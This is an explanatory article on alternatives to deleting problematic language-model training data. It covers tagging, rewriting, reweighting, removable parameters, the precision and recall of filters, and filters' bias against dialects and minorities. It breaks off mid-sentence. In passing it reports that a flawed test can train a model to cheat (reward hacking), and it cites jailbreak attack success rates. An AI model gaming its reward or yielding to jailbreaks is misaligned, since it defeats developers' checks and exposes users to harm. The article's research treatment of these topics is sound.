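# Flagging, weighting and explaining training data as alternatives to deleting it

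## Training data, deletion and its alternatives

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and it learns nearly all of its abilities from the documents its developers train it on. Much of that material comes from the web, and it includes slurs, factual errors, fraud scripts and weapons instructions. Developers usually respond by deleting documents, which they also call filtering. A classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) scores each document, and developers exclude those that score above a chosen threshold. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes experiments with five such thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3 on a scale of predicted toxicity.

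Instead of deleting a document from the training data, a developer can mark it, rewrite it with an explanation, change how much weight it gets in training, or direct what the model learns from it into a part that can be removed later. Which option makes sense depends on what is wrong with the document and on how training on a document affects the model's behaviour.

### How a model learns from an example

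Software first cuts each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of "learning", which may be one token or two ("learn" and "-ing"). The model then works through the text from left to right, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3). The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next.

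The loss measures how badly the model predicted the text. At each position it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the fragment "The quick brown fox" as an example. If the true next token is "jumps" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the probability was 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. The loss for the whole document is the sum of the losses at each position.

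Next the program computes the gradient, a list with one entry for every parameter. Parameters are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output, and each entry in the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The program then moves every parameter a small step the other way. In the simplest version:

new parameters = old parameters − (step size × example weight × gradient)

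An example's weight is normally one. A weight of zero amounts to deleting the example, and a weight of two has the effect of showing it twice. AdamW, which Zeng and colleagues describe as the default update rule in practice, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so an example's weight matters mainly relative to the weights of the others.

Each training update makes the token that actually comes next in the text more likely in that context. Other tokens become less likely only because the probabilities must add up to one. As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) notes, ordinary training does not explicitly penalise them. It has no term for truth or decency either, so a sentence that slanders an ethnic group produces the same kind of update as a sentence from an encyclopaedia, and the slander becomes a more likely continuation of similar text. The update is hard to remove because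 it is spread over parameters that the model also uses for all other text. According to *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), existing methods for removing knowledge after training can struggle to remove it completely without impairing other abilities.

Several alternatives to deletion rely on the model's predictions depending on context. If a warning or an explanation always accompanies the slander, the model can learn to predict the slander only in that context.

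### The stages of training

Developers repeat this procedure in stages, with different material in each. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its makers published the whole sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web crawls, academic papers and similar sources. Nobody can read a corpus of that size, so toxic, false, hazardous and unlicensed documents enter in bulk at this stage.

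Midtraining continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller and more specialised selection of data. The term has no standard definition, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later stages. In Olmo 3, midtraining covers 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. The model then trains on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. Leakage is a particular worry during midtraining because specialised data may contain questions that evaluators later use to test the model. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which such leakage made meaningless rewards as effective as correct ones in later training.

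After these stages the model still tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a large Llama model completing a phrase about the American president in 2006 with the right name, followed by loosely related web text. Supervised fine-tuning changes this by applying the next-token loss to demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer. Bad data here means answers that are wrong or show bad conduct. Lambert reports that stronger models now write most demonstrations, so their flaws can pass into the weaker models trained on them.

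Preference training uses pairs of answers, with a label for the better one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student needs to email a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer apologises and proposes a new deadline, while the other suggests that the student say they were busy. Developers often fit a reward model to such pairs. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In both methods, the labels reflect the habits of whoever made them, including what Lambert describes as a leaning towards long answers and certain kinds of formatting.

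In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. The reward may come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. There may be no document to delete at this stage, because the fault can lie in the reward. For example, if a test accepts programs that cheat, training will reinforce cheating. Lambert calls the reward in preference-based training a proxy at best and warns that models can over-optimise it.

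The order of training stages varies between models. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 had supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preference training, and one line of Olmo 3 went from the base model to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning.

### Activations, linear probes and attack success rate

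As a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations change with every input, whereas parameters stay fixed once training ends. Researchers study activations for signs of what information they encode about the text.

A linear probe is a simple classifier for activations. The researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, such as racist and not racist, and fits one coefficient to each activation value so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations hold that information in an easily readable form. This does not show that the model uses the information when it produces an answer.

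Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test that a model complies with. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured a rate of 44% for a base model with ordinary pretraining and 11% for one whose pretraining data they had tagged and rewritten. The rate depends on the requests, the judge and when the model is tested. After safety fine-tuning, all of their models had rates near zero, but the rate for the model with ordinary pretraining rose steeply once the researchers trained it further on harmless mathematics problems.

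### Five reasons to call an example problematic

Some examples contain false information or carry the wrong label, like an article with a wrong date or a polite comment that an annotator marked as abuse. Deleting them discards data that a developer could have corrected and used.

A misleading correlation is harder to see, because every example may be accurate while the pattern across them is misleading. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, tried an existing toxicity classifier on historical texts and found that it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters. Words such as "fear" and "army" also affected its scores. Removing one insult in capitals from the classifier's training data would have changed little. Adding more examples of harmless capitals, or giving more weight to the few already there, would address the pattern.

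A third group shows bad behaviour, such as an assistant flattering the user or a program that cheats its tests. The statements in this data may be true, but the model could imitate the behaviour. One possible remedy is to make clear to the model what kind of behaviour this is and in which contexts it belongs.

Hazardous knowledge is more dangerous the more accurate it is. Chen and colleagues wanted to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model. Putting a warning in front of a working recipe would not do this, because the full recipe would still be in the training data.

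Finally, a developer may have no right to hold a document, because it contains private records or an unlicensed book. The text itself seldom shows whether the developer has that right. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a corpus of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918 and checked 3,978 documents against the Internet Archive's records. The check found 13 scans from lending collections that hold modern books still in copyright. Kocur mainly wanted to keep modern text out, but a check on rights has to use records outside the text in the same way. This group also differs in practice because an example weight of zero protects the model but leaves the unlawfully held file on the developer's disk.

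### One pamphlet, six treatments

Suppose a corpus contains a 1912 pamphlet claiming that an immigrant group brings disease and crime, and demanding that the group be excluded. The pamphlet is invented, but archives hold many like it. Its copyright has expired, and historians value it as evidence of how such campaigns worked. Its claims are false, it ties a group to crime, and its language is hateful, but it contains no dangerous technical knowledge or private data.

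In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators whether to remove each of 500 sentences, what harm could follow from keeping it, and what harm could follow from removing it. The two questions about harm are also useful for deciding what to do with the pamphlet.

If the developer deletes the pamphlet, the model learns nothing from it, but may still learn the same accusations from documents the classifier missed. The model may also be worse at recognising the pamphlet's arguments when a user repeats them, or at answering a student's question about the campaign. For some material, especially hazardous knowledge, deletion can be worthwhile despite these drawbacks.

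A tag leaves the text in place and adds a signal. Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning token at random positions in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length. The model can learn from a tagged pamphlet both what the text says and that such language goes with the warning. The developer can then steer the model's output away from whatever tends to accompany the token. However, the model still has the knowledge, and Chen and colleagues object to conditional training in general because a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, might bring that knowledge out. This objection is serious for a weapons recipe but much weaker for a pamphlet whose claims are quoted in any history of immigration.

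Rewriting with context replaces the pamphlet with a text that reports its claims and explains what is wrong with them. Maini and colleagues used a model to turn a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was and connects it with racism. Training on the new version exposes a model to the subject and a judgement on it together. But a rewrite can also lose evidence and add errors, which matters for a historical source. The published opening of the conversation omits the town and the year, and it describes the victims as hanging from trees, which the original caption does not mention.

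Arnett and colleagues combine several treatments, choosing between them by score. Their classifier rates each text from 0 to 3 on five scales: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. Texts with low totals stay unchanged. If the total is 4 to 6, or any single scale reaches 3, a language model writes and justifies a content warning, which is in effect a long tag. If the total is 7 or more, the language model rewrites the text. The pamphlet would need points on at least three scales to reach 7, so if it preached only racial hatred, however extreme, it would just receive a warning. Unlike the rewriting in the Duluth example, theirs aims to remove the toxicity while keeping the original style. The corpus would then contain the 1912 pamphlet without the racism that was the reason for keeping it.

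Reweighting changes how much the pamphlet influences training. An example weight of 0.2 shrinks its contribution to an update to a fifth without changing the direction, so the model learns the same associations more weakly and gets no signal that the claims are false. Developers already weight data by quality. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, repeat better documents more often in Olmo 3's training mix. The weight could also depend on the intended use, and be higher in a research tool for historians than in a homework assistant.

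The developer can confine the pamphlet to removable parameters by letting its gradient change only a reserved block of the model. The model can discuss and even imitate the text while the block is in place. Once the developer removes the block, the model should behave much as if the pamphlet had never been in the corpus. The effect of removal needs testing, because training on other documents may have encoded the same claims in the remaining parameters.

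Keeping the pamphlet unchanged suits a model meant to write from the perspective of its period. Kocur trained models of up to 349 million parameters on the Polish corpus so that they would have no later knowledge to suppress, and warns that they reproduce antisemitic statements. A historian may want this behaviour, though it would be a defect in a general assistant. Other historical projects also rely on notices to people. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) alerts users of its dataset to racist and inaccurate material, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) promises warnings and guardrails with future public releases. A notice in the documentation has no effect on training, because it isn't part of the text the model is trained on.

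### Where explanation comes in

Explainability techniques help a developer choose among these treatments and check the result. Suppose that an assistant repeats the pamphlet's accusations. Training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, might point to a few hundred recent forum posts and show that the pamphlet hardly mattered. Deleting the pamphlet would then deprive historians of a source and barely change the assistant's behaviour. After a treatment, a linear probe can show whether the activations still distinguish the pamphlet's rhetoric from ordinary prose, and new test questions can show whether the assistant still repeats the accusations. An explanation changes neither the data nor the parameters, so the developer still has to act on it, and if it is wrong, they will treat the wrong documents.

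## What is lost when flagged data are deleted

Deleting a flagged document removes its fault, but also everything else a model could have learned from it. Most of the web text that developers discard isn't toxic, because filters also drop pages that are repetitive, badly formatted or in the wrong language. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether models perform better without such pages.

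### Training on the unfiltered web

Five filters were applied separately to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One kept pages that a classifier recognised as English (28.2% of the tokens), another removed pages with a lot of repeated text (45.3% remained), and a third required at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" (50.4% remained). The other two were the complete filtering recipes behind existing datasets. The RefinedWeb recipe, which combines these three rules with similar ones, kept 13% of the tokens. The DCLM-Baseline recipe also removes duplicates and applies a quality classifier, and it kept 2.1%.

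Mohri and colleagues then trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the full sample and on each filtered version. They varied the length of training, so the longest runs went over the same text many times. Each dataset's result was the best that any run achieved with it:

best loss for a dataset = minimum, over all model sizes and training lengths, of the loss on test texts

This leaves out the cost of training. That is fine for asking what the data contain, but a developer also has to consider what they can afford.

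The smallest model did better when trained on four of the five filtered versions than on the full sample, and longer training showed no sign of changing that. With models of 330 million parameters or more, the full sample eventually beat all five filtered versions, and larger models needed less training to reach that point. The test texts came from cleaned, educational and synthetic collections, which if anything gave the filtered versions an advantage. The unfiltered sample still won, given a large enough model and enough training, when Mohri and colleagues increased the DCLM-Baseline version from about 14 million tokens, arguably too few for any large model, to 100 million.

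Their explanation for the effect of model size is capacity. They illustrate it with a linear model trained on several tasks whose inputs it can tell apart. If the data contain *ρ* independent patterns with strengths *σ*₁ to *σ*_ρ, from strongest to weakest, and the model can represent only *r* of them, its lowest possible error is:

unavoidable noise + *σ*²_(r+1) + … + *σ*²_ρ

A model with enough capacity to learn every pattern can learn the junk without losing anything useful. A smaller model must leave out the weakest patterns, which may include useful ones it would have learned without the junk. Language models are far more complicated than this, so the formula makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

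Mohri and colleagues also tested two kinds of deliberately bad text. One consisted of documents built from a vocabulary of 10,000 words invented from random letters, and the other of extra web pages with the words in each page shuffled. Both hurt the 15-million-parameter model. At 330 million parameters, the random words did little damage, and the shuffled pages helped after about 11 billion tokens of training, even when they outnumbered the intact text several times over. With eight times as much shuffled text as intact text, the shuffled pages had not yet helped when training stopped. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large model can apparently use that. The benefit disappeared for the first token of a document, where the model has no earlier words to show whether the text is shuffled.

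These samples are tiny compared with Common Crawl. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million tokens before unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to a pool of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a training run takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens processed). They put the largest known training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The estimate also extends the trend across a 24,000-fold increase in pool size. They acknowledge that filtering still saves compute for now.

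The results also say little about safety, because a model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting slander. The study included no later training stages, and Mohri and colleagues accept that harmful data could be constructed, such as many documents that name Copenhagen as the capital of France. They derive a condition for when a filter would help. Let *p* be the share of relevant training examples that give the correct answer, *c* the share of correct examples the filter keeps, and *w* the share of wrong examples it keeps. The gain is then:

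−ln(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*/*c*)

The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong examples (*w*) than of the correct ones (*c*). If half the examples are correct and *w* is half of *c*, the gain is about 0.29. If 90% are already correct, the gain from the same filter is only 0.05. To see which case is closer to the web, Mohri and colleagues had a language model check pages matching exam questions in four subjects. For medical genetics, it found that an average of 2.8 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. But they chose subjects with rare keywords, and the balance could be much worse for accusations against immigrants.

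### Toxic text and later correction

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) later asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether including toxic text also makes a model easier to correct afterwards.

The idea comes from how models store concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the activations, but a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as:

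entanglement of *i* = largest value of |*v*_i · *v*_j| over all other concepts *j*

Here each *v* is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the direction for an unrelated concept, suppressing one will disturb the other. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept with few training examples was more entangled than the rest. As Li and colleagues added examples of it, its entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8.

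They then trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of text from C4, a cleaned web corpus. To this they added different amounts of text from the forum 4chan, so that toxic text made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Linear probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with the most 4chan text than in the one with none. The model with the most 4chan text also had more attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that supported highly accurate probes, which matters more for steering. This fits the toy result, but probe accuracy is only indirect evidence of lower entanglement.

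To reduce toxicity, Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, a form of steering that shifts the activations of 30 chosen attention heads away from the toxicity direction as the model generates text. The developer sets the strength of the shift. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from Perspective API, an automatic rater. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, a rough measure of damage to other abilities. Lower is better for both measures.

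| Steering | Pretraining data | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% toxic | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Weak | Clean | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% toxic | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium | Clean | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% toxic | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong | Clean | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% toxic | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

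Without steering, training on toxic text made the model more toxic. With steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at every strength, but it also lost more of its general ability, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar losses. With weak steering, the toxic-trained model was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it lost less general ability. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, the advantage depended on the test. The toxic-trained model did much better on ToxiGen, which uses prompts about demographic groups, but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts.

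Direct preference optimisation also reduced the ToxiGen score to a lower level for the model with 10% toxic data (27.45) than for the clean model (38.86), at nearly the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning made much less difference. Li and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak attack with 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time against the toxic-trained model and 46% against the clean one, but with so few requests, chance could explain the gap.

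An experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model can show that toxic text sometimes helps later correction, but not how much of it a developer should include. Toxicity after steering was lowest when toxic text made up 10% of the training data and rose beyond that, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own figure by testing. Their models were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, a small fraction of what Olmo 3 used, and those with more toxic text were also trained on more text overall. Anyone who runs the model without steering gets the more toxic version. The result also doesn't carry over to weapons instructions, because there the knowledge itself is dangerous.

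### Dialect and text about minorities

C4, the clean corpus in that experiment, had already lost some harmless text because its makers removed every text containing a word on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the blocklist disproportionately excluded text from and about minorities. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the removed text included inoffensive, non-sexual material about LGBTQ+ communities and text in African American and Hispanic-aligned English.

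Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. That version has 395 million documents, and a dialect classifier assigned 447,032 of them to African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. C4 has 365 million documents, of which the classifier assigned 280,604 to the dialect. By these counts, the blocklist removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American Language.

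The classifier often mislabelled other text as the dialect. When three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts it had picked out, they found features of the dialect in only 23% of those it was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The blocklist also removed some of the text it was meant to remove, since the annotators judged more of the text inappropriate or stereotyped in the version without it.

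Newer filters have a similar tendency. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. But even without the blocklist, the classifier identified only 0.11% of C4's documents as being in the dialect. People seldom publish everyday conversation online, so a developer who wants to represent it has to look for other sources as well as loosen the filters.

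Stranisci and colleagues audited four filters on sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions, and 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. A developer using the blocklist would lose a smaller share of all such sentences, because these percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged. A list of slurs, by contrast, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

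The two annotators in that study would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences in their sample, which deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed. They most often wanted to keep practical information, such as a description of how someone examines a wart, but also political opinions and first-person accounts. Neither this audit nor the work of Deas and colleagues included training models on the restored text, so we don't know how much worse the deletions make a model for the people concerned.

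### What quality filters select

Quality filters remove much more text than toxicity filters, and they affect different people. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on sentences naming known individuals. The sexual-vocabulary blocklist removed 2.3% of sentences naming Western men and 4.2% of those naming Western women, while one quality filter removed 44.6% of those naming Western men and 33.1% of those naming Western women. Outsiders can seldom run this kind of check on commercial models because, according to the paper's survey of 55 technical reports, developers now tend not to publish their filtering code or its results.

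Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied how the usual kind of quality filter works. A developer picks a small reference collection of good text and trains a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web text. For a document *x*, the ideal classifier's score is:

score(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

Here *p*_good and *p*_web are the probabilities of such a document in the reference collection and on the web. The developer keeps the documents with the highest scores. A document can score well because it resembles the reference text or because it is unlike most of the web.

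In experiments with 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on a set of science questions. But with most reference collections, stricter filtering past a certain point made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself. With two of the collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered data were worse at this than models trained on the unfiltered web text.

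They also tested whether a high score means quality in a broader sense. If one dataset is cleaner than another, training on it might help a model learn faster and so predict even the messier data better. This mostly happened when they shuffled the tokens in some documents to make the messier data. It didn't happen when they ranked documents by classifier score, and they conclude that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

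The choice of reference text therefore affects whose writing survives. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the assumptions about good language built into a widely used filter. GPT-3's quality filter was more likely to rate text from wealthier, urban and larger schools as high quality, according to a summary of the evidence in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit. *AboutMe* (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves and found that filters removed text from different occupations at different rates because the filters favoured certain topics.

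Quality filters can still be useful. Nait Saada and colleagues built a large reference collection and compared training on it with training on web text selected to match it. The selected text gave 53.8% accuracy and the collection 50.1%. They recommend filters mainly for removing bad text at scale. Their models never saw a document twice, while the unfiltered sample in the study by Mohri and colleagues often needed repeated passes and larger models to give better results than filtered data. Both results can hold, because a filter can improve the results of a fixed amount of training while discarding text that a larger model could use. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found a similar trade-off when deliberately removing medical text, since stricter filters also reduced performance on everything else. A developer who stores each document's quality score instead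 of deleting low-scoring documents can lower the threshold later for a larger model.

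## How problematic examples are flagged, and how often the flags are wrong

A stored score is useful only if it tracks the problem the developer cares about. To produce one, the developer defines a category, has people or a strong language model label a sample, trains a classifier on the labels, runs it over the corpus, picks a threshold and stores the results. Mistakes can enter at any step, and the classifier usually learns any mistakes in its labels.

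### From a definition to a score

Maini and colleagues defined harm on a scale from 0 (suitable for everyone) to 5 (such as violent threats or instructions for illegal acts). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages and gave a short reason for each score, such as "hate speech". They then trained small classifiers on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. Because most web pages score 0, a classifier could be right nearly every time by always predicting 0. To prevent this, they gave unsafe examples more weight in training, 100 times more for the bigger classifiers. A language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, also scored the pages using the same instructions. The final score is the higher of the classifier's score and Qwen's, which catches more unsafe pages but also includes the false alarms of both.

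In many cases, the definition of "problematic" determines whether an example is flagged before any classifier runs. On this scale, a brief mention of a political or religious belief scores 2 points, as does mild financial advice without a disclaimer. A threshold of 1 would flag both, and a threshold of 3 would flag neither.

Many filters only distinguish safe from toxic text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) add a "topical" category for pages that discuss a harm without promoting it, such as an encyclopaedia entry on riots. A historian's article quoting the 1912 pamphlet would be topical, though the pamphlet itself would be toxic. They had GPT-4o sort three million web pages into these categories. It classed 3.9% of pages in FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, as toxic and 10.6% as topical. A filter based only on subject would therefore remove almost three topical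 pages for every toxic one.

### Precision, recall and a million documents

Two measures describe how often a flag is wrong:

precision = harmful documents flagged / all documents flagged

recall = harmful documents flagged / all harmful documents

Suppose a corpus has one million documents, 1% of them harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones. It would flag 9,000 harmful documents and 49,500 benign ones, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

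| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 49,500 | 940,500 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is 9,000 / 58,500, or about 15%. Most flags are wrong because benign documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. In general, if *h* is the harmful share of the corpus, *r* the recall and *f* the share of benign documents wrongly flagged:

precision = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

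If half the documents in a test set are harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 95%. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, as might be true of weapons instructions, its precision drops below 0.2%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of harmful documents in the test set.

If the developer deletes everything flagged, the harmful share of the corpus falls from 1% to about 0.1%, but the developer also loses 49,500 benign documents. That is 5% of the benign text overall, but filters make more mistakes on some kinds of text than others, so a particular dialect or subject can lose far more than 5%.

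If the developer keeps the documents and stores the flags, it can run a slower, more expensive check on only the 58,500 flagged documents. If this check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm the flags on 8,100 harmful documents and 2,475 benign ones, raising precision to 77%, but it would also clear 900 harmful documents. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same words often cause errors in both classifiers.

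A reversible flag can still do damage once the developer acts on it. If the original flags became tags in the training text, 85% of the tagged documents would be benign, and the model would learn little about harm from the tag. Correcting a flag later does not change a model that has already trained on the data. Neither deletion nor flagging addresses the 1,000 harmful documents the classifier missed.

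Those misses are easy to overlook because a developer can measure precision by reading only flagged documents, whereas measuring recall takes a random sample of all documents. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured both for the labels that Bluesky, a social network, puts on posts. Precision was 0.837 on labelled posts, but recall was only 0.222 on a random sample of 1,000 posts. A platform may have reasons to label cautiously that don't apply to training data, but a developer who checked only flagged documents would likewise not see low recall.

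### Word lists, classifiers and language-model judges

A word list takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect, but it flags terms regardless of context. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a list of hate terms on web text, the five most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", which are common in history books and biographies.

Trained classifiers can take context into account, but different classifiers flag different text as harmful. In the same study, Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, a tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier used for the Dolma corpus flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Two developers who both report removing toxic text may therefore have removed quite different text.

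Quality scores are no substitute for harm detectors. A filter trained to prefer text resembling Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences, but at least 90% of those the detectors had flagged.

Language-model judges follow written instructions, so they are easier to adapt to a new category. Mendu and colleagues tested several models with the same instructions on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. The figures are for detecting toxic pages.

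| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Judge: GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Judge: Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Judge: Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Judge: DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Mendu and colleagues had refined the instructions for GPT-4o, so the comparison favours it, and newer models would probably do better. A developer who borrows the instructions should test them with their own model. Recall may also be lower on the open web than in this test. To find candidate pages, they ran a broad search prompt over a million pages, and harmful pages that the prompt missed had little chance of entering the test set. The type of text also matters, since GPT-4o's precision fell to 0.72 and its recall rose to 0.91 on a public set of short texts.

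Smaller judges can be oversensitive. Maini and colleagues describe a Llama model that gave a harm score of 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The article had jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball of radiation. A small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for preschoolers 3 points for "illegal activity". According to *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), judges given one sentence at a time often catch more than 85% of the harmful sentences (recall), but often fewer than 30% of the sentences they flag are harmful (precision).

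Running a large judge over trillions of tokens is expensive, so developers often use its labels to train a smaller classifier. Mendu and colleagues trained a 149-million-parameter model this way, and it reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81. However, those figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, and the small model reproduced at least one of GPT-4o's weaknesses, a tendency to flag news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them.

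### Signals from training itself

Training can also reveal suspicious examples without a separate harm classifier. If a model still has a high loss on an example after many passes, the example may be mislabeled.

Dataset cartography, a method from 2020, applies this idea to data with labels. After each of *E* passes through the data, the developer records the probability *p* that the model gives to an example's label:

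confidence = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_E) / *E*

variability = standard deviation of *p*₁, …, *p*_E

The model never learns examples with low confidence and low variability, and these are a good place to look for wrong labels. High variability suggests that an example is ambiguous.

Confident learning checks each label against predictions from a model that was not trained on that example. It sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class across the examples labeled with it. Suppose the threshold for "not abusive" is 0.85, and an annotator has labeled a polite comment as abusive. If the model gives the comment a 0.93 probability of being "not abusive", the method flags the label as a likely error.

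These methods are less useful for ordinary pretraining text, which has no labels to check. High loss can come from garbled text, but also from a difficult proof or an under-represented dialect, and slander made of stock phrases may have very low loss. A developer can use high loss to decide what to inspect, but not as evidence of harm. Other flags rely on directions in a model's activations that correspond to a behaviour, or on estimates of how much an example influenced that behaviour.

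### Documents, sentences and tokens

Flags on whole documents are simple to store and apply, but one vile comment can get a long forum thread flagged in full. Classifiers that can read only short passages make this worse. Maini and colleagues split long pages into chunks and scored each page by its highest-scoring chunk. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign chunks, independently of one another, a benign page of 50 chunks has a 39% chance of being flagged. Flagging single sentences spares the rest of the page, but a sentence alone may not show whether the writer is endorsing a claim or quoting it.

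Flags on individual tokens are the most precise, provided the classifier can use the surrounding text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (early 2026), Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge, a stand-in for a dangerous subject, out of models while preserving biology. Nobody had labelled medical tokens at that scale, so they made the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

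Rathi and Radford took an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One language model described what each feature responded to, and another picked out the medical descriptions. They then dropped features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600. A token counted as medical if the activation of at least two of these features was four or more standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

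This process was too expensive for a whole corpus, so they used its labels to train a linear probe on the activations of a much smaller language model. That model reads text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may be what shows whether it means an illness or a computer program. They report accuracy as an F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

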